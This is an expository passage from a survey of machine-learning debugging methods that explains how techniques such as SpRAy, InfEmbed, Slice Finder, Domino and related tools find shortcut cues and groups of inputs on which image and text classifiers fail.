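Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 classes of object. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The two did about equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score for ranking images, at most 100%) of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

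The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The remaining two, one of upright images and one of wide ones, centred on a source tag, a small copyright mark near the bottom edge of about a fifth of the horse images. When the researchers edited the tag out of a picture, the model no longer classified it as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classification changed from car to horse. Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's output.

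The team already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. The deep network's fault, which concerned aeroplanes, was new to them. This network accepts only square images, so the team had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border, which usually adds strips of plain blue to a photograph of an aeroplane in flight. They had examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used these strips. But the eigenvalues for aeroplanes had several large gaps, and one small cluster contained heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom borders.

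To test the suspicion, the team made the images square in five other ways: mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, or padding it with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score, with noise lowering it most. Adding plain strips of a fitting colour to photographs without aeroplanes raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network had evidently learned to treat a featureless border as a sign of an aeroplane. However, most of the relevance for this class still lay on the aeroplanes themselves, so the network did not depend mainly on the border.

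SpRAy uses only heatmaps, so neither discovery required a list of wrong answers. Most of the heatmaps in these clusters belonged to images that the models classified correctly, which means SpRAy can find a fault that has caused few failures so far, or none. Comparing the two models' scores class by class was much less helpful, because birds, dogs and sheep stood out rather than horses, boats and aeroplanes, the classes with the odd strategies.

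Heatmaps can also correct a misleading count. Both models seemed to do better on horse pictures that contained hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. The heatmaps confirm this only for the Fisher vector model, since the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees. The deep network may have done better on these pictures because they often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and it found every horse in the group of images with the tallest, narrowest outlines.

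Finding a cluster does not measure how much harm a cue does. The tag helped the Fisher vector model on this benchmark, where the model's recall was considerably higher for horses with a tag than for those without. Estimating the harm elsewhere would require images that show the tag or a horse, but not both.

### Grouping relevance by what it falls on

The tag ended up in two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, and the tag falls in different cells in upright and wide pictures. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that this is a general weakness. A heatmap shows where the relevance lies but not what is there, so a watermark that appears in different corners would probably produce a separate cluster for each corner.

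One remedy is to cluster relevance from a deeper layer of the network, where different units tend to respond to different kinds of feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that this also helps when two cues occupy the same pixels, such as a colour cast and a background texture. In their handwritten-digit example, half of the zeros are red and all the remaining digits are white. The heatmaps for zeros form two clusters, one for zeros the network recognises by colour and one for those it recognises by shape. On harder data, SpRAy struggled with complex cues and very rare groups.

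Hinns and Martens take a different route with Segment Attribution Tables, which sort relevance by named parts of the image. A segmentation model first outlines parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The table then lists, for each part,

mean saliency = sum of the heatmap values inside the part ÷ number of pixels in the part.

Averaging these values over many images shows which parts matter most for a class, wherever they appear. The tables also record each part's rank within its own image, which avoids the need to compare raw scores from different images. Schwenke and Atzmueller warned that such scores may not be on the same scale.

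To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras. They stamped a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images and varied the share of marked zebra images between networks. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra images carried it. The effect on accuracy was still small at 25%, when accuracy on test images with the watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points from accuracy on the same images without it. The difference eventually reached 50 points, when a network had learned only the mark and called every unmarked animal a horse.

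This test made detection easier than in practice, because the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of twelve parts for the segmentation model to find. A developer who does not suspect a watermark may not list it. The segmentation model can also work without a list, but it may miss small objects or outline a whole animal where the developer needs its parts. One way of combining the tables ranks a part last in any image where the segmentation model misses it, so a part can seem unimportant just because it is hard to detect.

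The tables were also useful for comparing two versions of a model. Hinns and Martens trained one network on action photographs in which the background was almost always a rock wall for climbing, an underwater scene for diving, and open water for fishing. They trained a second network on a mixture with more varied backgrounds. The second network gave more weight to the person in all three classes, but the person was the most influential part in only one of the six combinations of network and class.

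Some cues have no visible outline. For instance, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called OSCAR. OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions in each image by mean attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set to produce a single ranking for each model. It does this for the audited model, a model trained to predict sex, and a baseline trained on the audited model's task but with data balanced by sex. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the baseline's ranking does, the audited model may be using sex as a shortcut.

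Because the comparison is a correlation between rankings, it comes with a significance test, which SpRAy lacks. In experiments on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations varied with how strongly sex was associated with the label in the training data. The evidence is still correlational, and users must choose the attribute to test in advance and have labels for it. SpRAy needs neither a chosen attribute nor labels for it, so the two methods suit different stages of an audit.

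### Four sources of error in cancer reports

Attributions for text are easier to combine, since each word is already a named feature. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, a 2025 paper by Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, combines them for a network that reads pathology reports for American cancer registries. The registries require 97% accuracy, but when the network had to answer for every report, it chose the right histology (the type of tumour, out of 599) for 78.6% of them. The team therefore trained a version that can abstain. It reached the target but abstained on histology for about 78% of reports, and the researchers wanted to know why so many were difficult.

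They scored each word by combining the gradient of the network's output with the word's embedding. This took one or two seconds per report, compared with several minutes for LIME, a method that repeatedly removes words and records the effect. They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each report and a column for each word, adding up the scores when a word occurred several times in a report. The analysis covered about 13,000 reports on the four most common types of lung and breast cancer.

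The researchers did not cluster the rows. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows differ most, and plotted every report along the first two. Among the lung reports that the network was willing to classify, three rays extended from the centre of the plot, one each for adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and small cell carcinoma. Reports that named only one type lay on its ray, while reports with words for two types lay beside a ray. The positions of the wrong answers, together with the registries' coding rules, suggested four sources of error:

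- **Related classes.** Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are both kinds of non-small cell carcinoma, but the training procedure treated all three as unrelated alternatives.
- **Label noise.** Some errors lay directly on a ray, so the report supported only the network's answer. Registry staff may have taken the official label from other documents, and every report on a tumour carries the same label whatever its text contains.
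- **Insufficient information.** Some breast cancer reports contained none of the words that identify a type. The network tended to call these ductal carcinoma, by far the most common type.
- **Conflicting evidence.** Some reports contained words for two or more types, such as "squamous" in one sentence and "non-small cell" in another.

The team read all 29 reports that the network had wrongly classified as squamous cell carcinoma, and the reports supported the distinction between label noise and conflicting evidence. A better network alone would not correct noisy labels or supply information missing from a report. The share of errors from each source is unclear, because the researchers capped each combination of true and predicted class at 1,000 reports. The cap keeps common errors from crowding out rare ones, but the number of points in the plot therefore does not reflect how often an error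 occurs. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest removing noisy reports from the training data and penalising confusions between related classes less, but they have not yet shown that either step improves the classifier.

### Which weights malfunction

Heatmaps and word scores can only highlight what is in the input, so they may have nothing to mark when the failing inputs all lack the same thing, such as a chest drain. Failures can also be compared using the network's weights. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) score each weight by how strongly the loss on an image depends on it. They call these scores parameter-space saliency.

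The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, using an image from outside the training set, and takes the magnitudes. It then averages the magnitudes within each filter, a small block of weights that detects one pattern. Filters in early layers have large gradients on almost all images, so the score of filter k is standardised:

score of filter k = (sₖ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ,

where sₖ is the filter's average gradient magnitude on this image, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantity over the validation set. A high score means that the loss is unusually sensitive to this filter on this image.

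To check whether high-scoring filters contribute to errors, Levin and colleagues switched them off in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Switching off the top 100 filters for each misclassified image reduced confidence in the wrong answer by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. The share of these images that the network classified correctly peaked at 12%, when about 30 filters were off. The scores therefore identify filters that contribute to an error, although switching them off rarely corrects it.

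The list of scores for an image can also serve as an embedding. Among misclassified images, the nearest neighbours usually involved the same two classes, sometimes with the true and predicted classes swapped. One group contained beagles mistaken for basset hounds and basset hounds mistaken for beagles. Leg length is a major difference between the breeds, and these photographs either cut off the dog's legs or were taken from a high angle. The swapped cases probably appear together because the method discards the sign of each gradient.

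If such neighbours fail for a similar reason, correcting one should help correct the others. The researchers took a single training step on one misclassified image at a time, adjusting only its highest-scoring filters. Adjusting 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the image as often as adjusting the whole network. It also corrected more of the image's neighbours, from a separate test collection, than adjusting 150 random filters did. This is good evidence that the neighbours depend on the same filters, but weaker evidence that they fail for a shared visual reason. A step that only made the network more likely to output "beagle" would also correct other misclassified beagles.

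The method can also connect filters with something a person can see by highlighting the pixels that raise the scores of chosen filters. In one photograph, the network gave "killer whale" a probability of 78% and the correct answer, "great white shark", 4%. The highlighted pixels lay on a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone left "killer whale" ahead, 53% to 12%. Covering both put "great white shark" ahead, 44% to 24%. When the researchers pasted the highlighted region onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suspect that the network associates killer whales with sea animals near man-made structures, which are common in ImageNet's pictures of killer whales.

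### Errors with the same training examples behind them

The beagle photographs raise the question of when two errors have the same reason. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) answers this with influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training data. The paper calls a slice coherent if the model's errors in it are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples influenced them in the same way.

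For a training example z′ and a test example z, they use Koh and Liang's formula with the opposite sign:

influence of z′ on z = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is again the gradient of the loss and H the Hessian. A negative value therefore marks a training example that made the test loss worse. Listing the influence of every training example on z gives a complete description of where the prediction came from. In principle, one could cluster these lists directly, but each has as many entries as the training set has examples.

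Wang and colleagues shorten the lists with an approximation. They replace H⁻¹ with a product of smaller matrices, Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where λ is diagonal, and define the influence embedding of any example as

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z).

The dot product of two embeddings, μ(z′)ᵀμ(z), is the approximate influence of z′ on z. In most of the experiments, an embedding has 100 numbers, however large the training set is. Two test examples with similar embeddings provably have similar lists of influences, so the method, InfEmbed, computes the embeddings of all test examples and clusters them with k-means. A variant keeps splitting the clusters until it finds slices below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size.

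A simplified case shows what brings two examples together. If only the last layer's weights count and H plays no part, the similarity of two examples is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′.

Here x is the network's internal representation of an example, y is its true label written as a list of zeros with a single 1, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose a network gives a beagle a probability of 0.1 for "beagle" and 0.9 for "basset hound". Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9). When this beagle is compared with a second beagle misclassified in the same way, the first factor is 1.62. When it is compared with a basset hound mistaken for a beagle with equal confidence, the factor is −1.62, so InfEmbed tends to separate these two kinds of mistake, which Levin and colleagues' method groups together. For a beagle that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.018.

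On benchmarks with planted faults, InfEmbed mostly did better than earlier methods. The dcbench benchmark contains 1,235 models with errors due to rare groups, spurious correlations or noisy labels. InfEmbed beat Domino, the best earlier method there, in eight of nine combinations of fault and data type. For rare groups in natural photographs, 65% of the ten highest-ranked examples in a slice belonged to the planted group, compared with 40% for Domino. On a second benchmark of synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weak spots, against 85% for the next best method, but its false discovery rate was also higher (15% against 7%). InfEmbed also had better coherence scores than Domino, but these are less informative because they measure the quantity that InfEmbed minimises.

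Some of the slices it found in ordinary data were surprising. In one slice from ImageNet, a network often misclassified two unrelated classes, vine snakes and analogue clocks. To find the cause, the researchers looked for the slice's "opponents", the training examples that most increased its loss. All the opponents they show contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. A heatmap of one misclassified snake would hardly have revealed that clocks were part of the problem.

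Wang and colleagues also repeated a test from the bone-age study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heatmaps had done poorly. They planted a tag, a stripe or a blur in every training X-ray of one age group and left the test images unchanged. In all three cases, the worst slice consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the planted signal. InfEmbed connected failures on test images without the signal to training images that had it. A user would still have to recognise the signal. Because every training image of the age group carried it, the user might instead conclude that the age group itself was difficult, especially if the signal was a faint blur.

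### What remains for a person to do

Each of these methods depends on the explanations it combines. Guided backpropagation, for instance, produces similar maps even for a network with random weights, so clusters of its maps would mostly describe the images. Influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, and InfEmbed adds further approximations by using a simplified H and, at times, only some of the layers. Random errors may cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a bias that affects all of them does not. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) also cites work showing that someone can deliberately alter a model so that its heatmaps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same, in which case an auditor who clustered the heatmaps would learn nothing reliable about the model.

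Clustering reduces the number of heatmaps a person must read, but some reading remains. Anders and colleagues note that SpRAy still takes considerable manual work on a dataset with many classes, such as ImageNet, and they developed an extension that automates more of the search. They also worry more broadly that investigators tend to find what they expect. Clustering helps with this because it produces groups that nobody chose in advance, as it did with the aeroplanes. Someone who knows the task must still decide whether a cluster represents a fault. For example, hurdles are a poor reason to recognise a horse, but the heatmaps don't distinguish them from a legitimate feature such as a mane.

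Describing a cluster in words can introduce further error. Wang and colleagues used InfEmbed to examine a language model that sorted 7,600 news stories by topic and made 475 mistakes. Nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3% contained about 90% of those mistakes. One slice held 45 business stories that the model had classified as "world", and the researchers suggest that the model may assign that label to any text that names a country. Another held 139 stories, mostly labelled "science and technology" in the dataset, that the model had mostly classified as "business". Many were about technology companies, so the dataset's labels may be wrong rather than the model's.

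The very low accuracy of these slices results partly from the method. InfEmbed uses the true labels to compute its embeddings, which makes wrong answers easy to separate from right ones. A slice with 0% accuracy therefore does not mean that the model fails on every business story that names a country. Checking that would require measuring the model's accuracy on all such stories, including those it classified correctly.

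## How do algorithms find groups of inputs on which a model fails?

Clustering explanations first requires an explanation for every example. Slice discovery methods instead search the inputs, correct labels and model outputs directly for error slices that nobody has labelled in advance. A person then usually looks through each slice and tries to say what its members share.

### The slice discovery problem

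*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem formally. A slice discovery method takes a trained classifier h and n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and returns a set of slicing functions, ψ₁ to ψₖ. Each function takes an input and its label, and outputs 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. Because these functions need the label, they can sort X-rays with a known diagnosis but cannot flag undiagnosed ones.

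A useful slice must meet two demands, underperformance and coherence. A model underperforms on a slice if

average score inside the slice < average score outside it − ε,

where the user chooses the margin ε. For the models they trained, Eyuboglu and colleagues measured accuracy and set the margin at 10 percentage points. Coherence has no comparable formula in their account. It means that the members share a concept that an expert in the field would recognise, such as "collapsed lung without a drain".

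Either requirement, low accuracy or coherence, is easy to meet alone. The model has zero accuracy on the set of all its errors, but those inputs may have nothing else in common. The set of all X-rays of women is coherent, but the model may do well on it.

Even a group that meets both demands can mislead, because a model that gets every example in the group wrong may still get similar inputs right, as with the slices of news stories that InfEmbed found. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the performance gap over all examples that match a description, not just those in the slice.

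The labelled examples must come from outside the training set, and developers often use the validation set. Deep networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the few remaining errors are a poor guide to how a model handles new inputs. Developers also need a second held-out set to check the result, because the search tends to pick up examples that the model got wrong by chance. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit their slicing functions on validation data and apply them to test data.

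### Searching the columns of a table

Tables are the easiest case because their columns already have names. A slice can be defined by a condition such as "country = Germany", or by several conditions joined by "and". *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduces Slice Finder, a tool for such data. Its main example is a model that uses census records, covering about 30,000 people and 15 columns, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

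Slice Finder compares losses rather than counting errors. The log loss is 0 for a perfect model and 0.693 for one that always gives both answers a probability of one half. The census model's loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates. To judge the size of such differences, Slice Finder computes an effect size:

φ = √2 × (L_S − L_R) ÷ √(σ_S² + σ_R²).

L_S and L_R are the average losses on the slice and on the rest of the data, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances of the individual losses. A value of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

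A slice can have a high loss but a small effect size. People in professional occupations had a higher loss than men, at 0.45, but an effect size of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for men. The difference comes largely from the comparison group, which is the rest of the data. Men are compared with women, whose loss is 0.22, while professionals are compared with people in all other occupations, whose loss works out at about 0.33.

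A large effect in a small slice may still be luck, so Slice Finder also applies Welch's t-test:

t = (L_S − L_R) ÷ √(σ_S²/n_S + σ_R²/n_R),

where n_S and n_R are the numbers of examples. The test alone would not be enough either, since in a very large dataset even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

The search starts with broad slices and narrows them:

1. Slice Finder sorts numeric columns into ranges and forms every slice with a single condition.
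2. It puts the slices whose effect size reaches a chosen threshold into a queue, with the largest slices first.
3. It tests the queued slices for significance and reports those that pass.
4. It adds one more condition to each slice that failed on effect size or significance, and repeats the process.

Slice Finder does not subdivide a slice it has already reported. If the model does badly on all Germans, the slice of German men would be smaller and harder to interpret, and reporting it too would add little. The search stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for or has none left to try.

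Testing many slices produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, eight independent tests on slices with no real problem have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 100 such tests have a chance of over 99%. The Bonferroni correction is a standard remedy, but it requires the user to know the number of tests in advance and becomes very strict when that number is large.

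Slice Finder uses α-investing instead. It starts with an error budget, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each significant result. This keeps the expected number of false slices below a chosen fraction, α, of the expected number of slices reported. Chung and colleagues chose a policy that uses the whole budget on each test. This is risky if early tests are not significant, but Slice Finder tests large slices first, and these are the most likely to give significant results.

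The five top slices for the census model were as follows.

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married, living with a civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

Anyone can understand these slices without looking at individual records. But the first three must describe largely the same people, so the list contains fewer separate problems than it seems to. The slices also do not explain why the model does worse on married people.

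Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data into non-overlapping groups. It found the same first slice, but its second combined four conditions and contained seven people. When the team flipped labels to create problems, the full search located them most accurately, followed by the tree and then k-means clustering.

The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, so searching large tables requires shortcuts. Slice Finder still found most of the problematic slices when run on 1/128 of the census data, about 234 people. *AutoSlicer* (2022) limits the number of conditions per slice, drops slices below a minimum size and uses p-values to decide which slices to extend first.

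### Why images and text need embeddings

An X-ray at a common size of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and a group of X-rays defined by the value of one pixel means nothing to a radiologist. The image has no column for a feature such as a chest drain, and hospital records supply only a few columns, such as age and sex.

Embeddings can substitute for columns, because a region of an embedding may correspond to a concept such as "no drain". However, a slice found in an embedding is a set of images with no description of what they share. Chung and colleagues rejected clustering for tables because of a similar problem. The members of a cluster often differ on many columns, which makes the cluster hard to summarise.

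The methods below differ in where the embedding comes from, how they use the model's errors and what shape of group they look for.

### GEORGE: clusters within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which builds on the finding that k-means partly separated images of collapsed lungs with and without drains. GEORGE clusters the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer separately for each class. In one example, a network trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions had separated benign images with a brightly coloured patch from those without one, although the labels did not record patches.

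Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the model's own features to find these groups. The model's answer depends only on its last hidden layer, so if two groups within a class had exactly the same distribution in that layer, the model would do equally well on both. If it does worse on one group, the two must be at least partly separable there, and the larger the difference in accuracy, the more separable they are. The failing group may not form a distinct cluster, though, because it might only be shifted towards the wrong side of the decision boundary while overlapping heavily with the rest of its class.

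GEORGE compresses the activations before clustering them, using UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together. Ordinary clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare groups on which the model did badly. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares how close points are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other cluster. It then splits the clusters more finely and discards splits that look spurious.

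GEORGE mainly finds natural subdivisions of a class and then compares the model's performance on them, so the model's errors play little part in forming the clusters. It was designed to supply groups for retraining, which requires sorting every example, not just the failures. Because it works within each class separately, it cannot group errors that span several classes.

### Spotlight: regions of high loss

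d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for failures directly. Their method also uses the model's last hidden layer, but it looks for one region where the average loss is high and ignores the rest of the space. A spotlight has a centre μ and a precision τ, and gives example i the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where xᵢ is the example's embedding. An example at the centre has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero at a distance of 1/√τ. With ℓᵢ as the loss on example i, the algorithm chooses the centre and precision that maximise

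Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σᵢ kᵢ, provided that Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S.

The minimum size S prevents the spotlight from shrinking to the single example with the highest loss. The optimisation starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and starts again.

Searching for a region of high-loss inputs can reveal a systematic failure that a list of the worst examples misses. d'Eon and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier on 20,000 Amazon reviews. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a high star rating. The first region their method found, or "spotlight", contained reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently classified as negative.

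Separate spotlights for a gender classifier on photographs of faces picked out profile views, young children and faces in shadow. Others contained mostly Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The algorithm had no labels for pose, age or race. Each of GEORGE's clusters on the same data contained faces of a single gender but with a mixture of poses, lighting and obstructions.

The results on chest X-rays were less clear. Two spotlights gathered images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to see among the images with the highest losses. The researchers could not interpret the other groups because they lacked training in radiology.

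### Domino: a mixture of embeddings, labels and predictions

Spotlight cannot distinguish a missed pneumothorax from a false alarm if the two have the same loss. Domino can, because it models the label and the prediction separately. It also replaces the classifier's own features with a cross-modal embedding, which places images and text in the same space. This lets Domino suggest a phrase to describe each group of inputs it finds. For ordinary photographs, it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

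Domino assumes that each example comes from one of several slices. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with its own centre and spread. Each slice also has its own probability for every label and every prediction. Given the slice, Domino treats the embedding, label and prediction as independent. It fits the slices by maximising the log-likelihood

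Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

Here P(Sⱼ) is the prior probability of slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. The exponent γ sets the weight of the label and prediction relative to the embedding. When γ is 0, the label and prediction have no effect, and Domino clusters the embeddings like an ordinary Gaussian mixture.

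The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between computing how strongly each example belongs to each slice and using these memberships to update each slice's centre, spread and probabilities.

An invented example shows how γ affects slice membership. A classifier has missed a collapsed lung, so the label is "pneumothorax" and the prediction is "no pneumothorax". Two slices, A and B, have equal priors. The embedding fits B better, with relative likelihoods of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. But the label has a probability of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, and the prediction has 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B. The input's membership in A is A's product divided by the sum of both products.

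| γ | Product for A | Product for B | Membership of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 × √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.255 | 0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.157 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.035 | 0.86 |

Judged by appearance alone, the X-ray belongs with B. Once the type of error counts, it moves to A, where missed pneumothoraces are common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. This large value keeps the label and prediction influential alongside the embedding, which describes the input's appearance. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, and the likelihood of such an embedding is a product of 128 factors. In the example, the label and prediction together favour A by 14.4 to 1, and raising this to the tenth power gives about 380 billion to 1. The embedding would still cancel this out if each of its factors favoured B by only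 1.23 to 1.

In Domino's experiments, starting from k-means clusters of the embeddings produced final slices that mixed correct answers with errors. Domino therefore starts each slice with examples that nearly all share one combination of label and prediction, such as missed pneumothoraces.

Domino sorts all the data into slices, so some slices contain mostly correct answers. It fits 25 slices and returns those in which the overall distributions of labels and predictions differ most, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. In slice A, 90% of the labels but only 20% of the predictions are "pneumothorax", which gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. In slice B, the corresponding shares are 50% and 90%, which gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so A ranks higher. But a slice made up of equal numbers of misses and false alarms would score zero, even though every answer in it is wrong. Starting from a single type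 of error makes such slices less likely but does not rule them out.

### PlaneSpot: a map in two dimensions

A simpler way to include errors is to append each example's loss to its embedding and run an ordinary clustering algorithm. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the loss. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which avoids the problem by reducing each embedding to two numbers.

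PlaneSpot works on one class at a time. It compresses the classifier's features to two coordinates with scvis, a technique biologists developed to tell cell types apart, and rescales each coordinate to run from 0 to 1. It then adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w, and clusters the resulting points with a Gaussian mixture. It chooses the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters.

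PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors among 50 images scores 0.8 × 40 = 32. One with 60 errors among 300 images scores only 0.2 × 60 = 12, despite having more errors. The rule favours large clusters that the model consistently gets wrong.

A two-dimensional map also lets a person look for groups by eye. When Plumb and colleagues inspected maps of several large datasets, they could see some documented weaknesses as small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would probably have missed. But compressing hundreds of dimensions into two discards information, and a failing group may be distinct only in the discarded information.

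### Manifold compactness: coherence in the objective

These methods all assume that inputs which are close together or form a cluster will also make sense to a person as a group, instead of measuring that coherence directly. Yu and colleagues propose an explicit measure of coherence, called manifold compactness, and include it in the quantity their algorithm maximises.

They first link each example to its k nearest neighbours in a pretrained embedding, usually with k = 10. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice S is

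MC(S) = (1/|S|) × sum of qᵢⱼ over all pairs i, j in S,

the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If every member had three of its ten neighbours in the slice, the compactness would be 3.

Following links between neighbours allows a group to be stretched or curved, whereas Spotlight requires it to be ball-shaped. In a test on photographs of celebrities, compactness rose as groups narrowed, from 0.07 for the whole collection to 0.35 for people with blond hair and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, a more familiar measure of spread, should have fallen as groups narrowed, but it sometimes rose, as it did from 36.2 for all blond people to 39.6 for blond men.

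The algorithm, Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD), gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, provided that Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

The first sum is larger when the chosen examples have high losses, and the second, weighted by λ, is larger when they are neighbours. The slice contains at most a fraction α of the n examples. To find another slice, the user removes the first and runs the search again.

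Among images of people with blond hair, MCSD returned images of men. We would expect a classifier that associates blond hair with women to fail on these images. MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for tasks other than classification. For an object detector trained on driving scenes, it found groups of night-time images for both pedestrians and traffic lights.

Compactness still depends on the embedding. If CLIP places two unrelated kinds of image side by side, MCSD will count them as coherent.

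The main differences between the five methods are as follows.

| Method | Embedding | Use of errors | Groups returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The model's last hidden layer | Mainly after clustering | Clusters within a class |
| Spotlight | The model's last hidden layer | Maximises average loss | One dense region at a time, across classes |
| Domino | CLIP or a similar network | Models labels and predictions | The worst of 25 overlapping distributions |
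| PlaneSpot | The model's last hidden layer, in two dimensions | Adds confidence as a third coordinate | Clusters within a class |
| MCSD | A pretrained network | Maximises loss and compactness together | One set of neighbours at a time, up to a fixed size |

More recent methods compare or group examples differently. *AIA²* (2026) combines an embedding with the model's full list of predicted probabilities, links nearest neighbours and looks for communities in the resulting graph. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that predict named concepts before choosing a class, and clusters their errors by those concept predictions. InfEmbed, described earlier, compares examples by the training data that influenced them.

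### What the choice of embedding changes

An algorithm can only find groups that its embedding separates. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this by running Domino's clustering step on different embeddings of the same photographs, using trained classifiers with planted faults. The share of the ten top-ranked examples that belonged to the group with the planted fault was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP than with the classifier's own features. A network pretrained on images alone did as well as CLIP, so the advantage on these classifiers probably came from broad training rather than from text.

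The gap was much smaller for spurious correlations. A classifier that relies on drains has to represent them, so it is reasonable to look for them in its own features, but one that fails on a rare group may never have learned to represent what sets that group apart. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own features were likewise competitive for spurious correlations and the worst choice for rare groups and noisy labels.

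The method of grouping can matter as much as the features. d'Eon and colleagues warn that if a classifier told waterbirds from landbirds by their backgrounds, its features would mostly describe the background, so a spotlight could not easily separate the kinds of bird. GEORGE clusters each kind of bird separately, so it can use the background to distinguish waterbirds over water from those over land.

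A general-purpose embedding can also be unsuited to the data. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, so it is likely to represent X-rays poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained their own medical embeddings, one on 89,651 pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. A hospital without such reports may have to use the classifier's own features instead.

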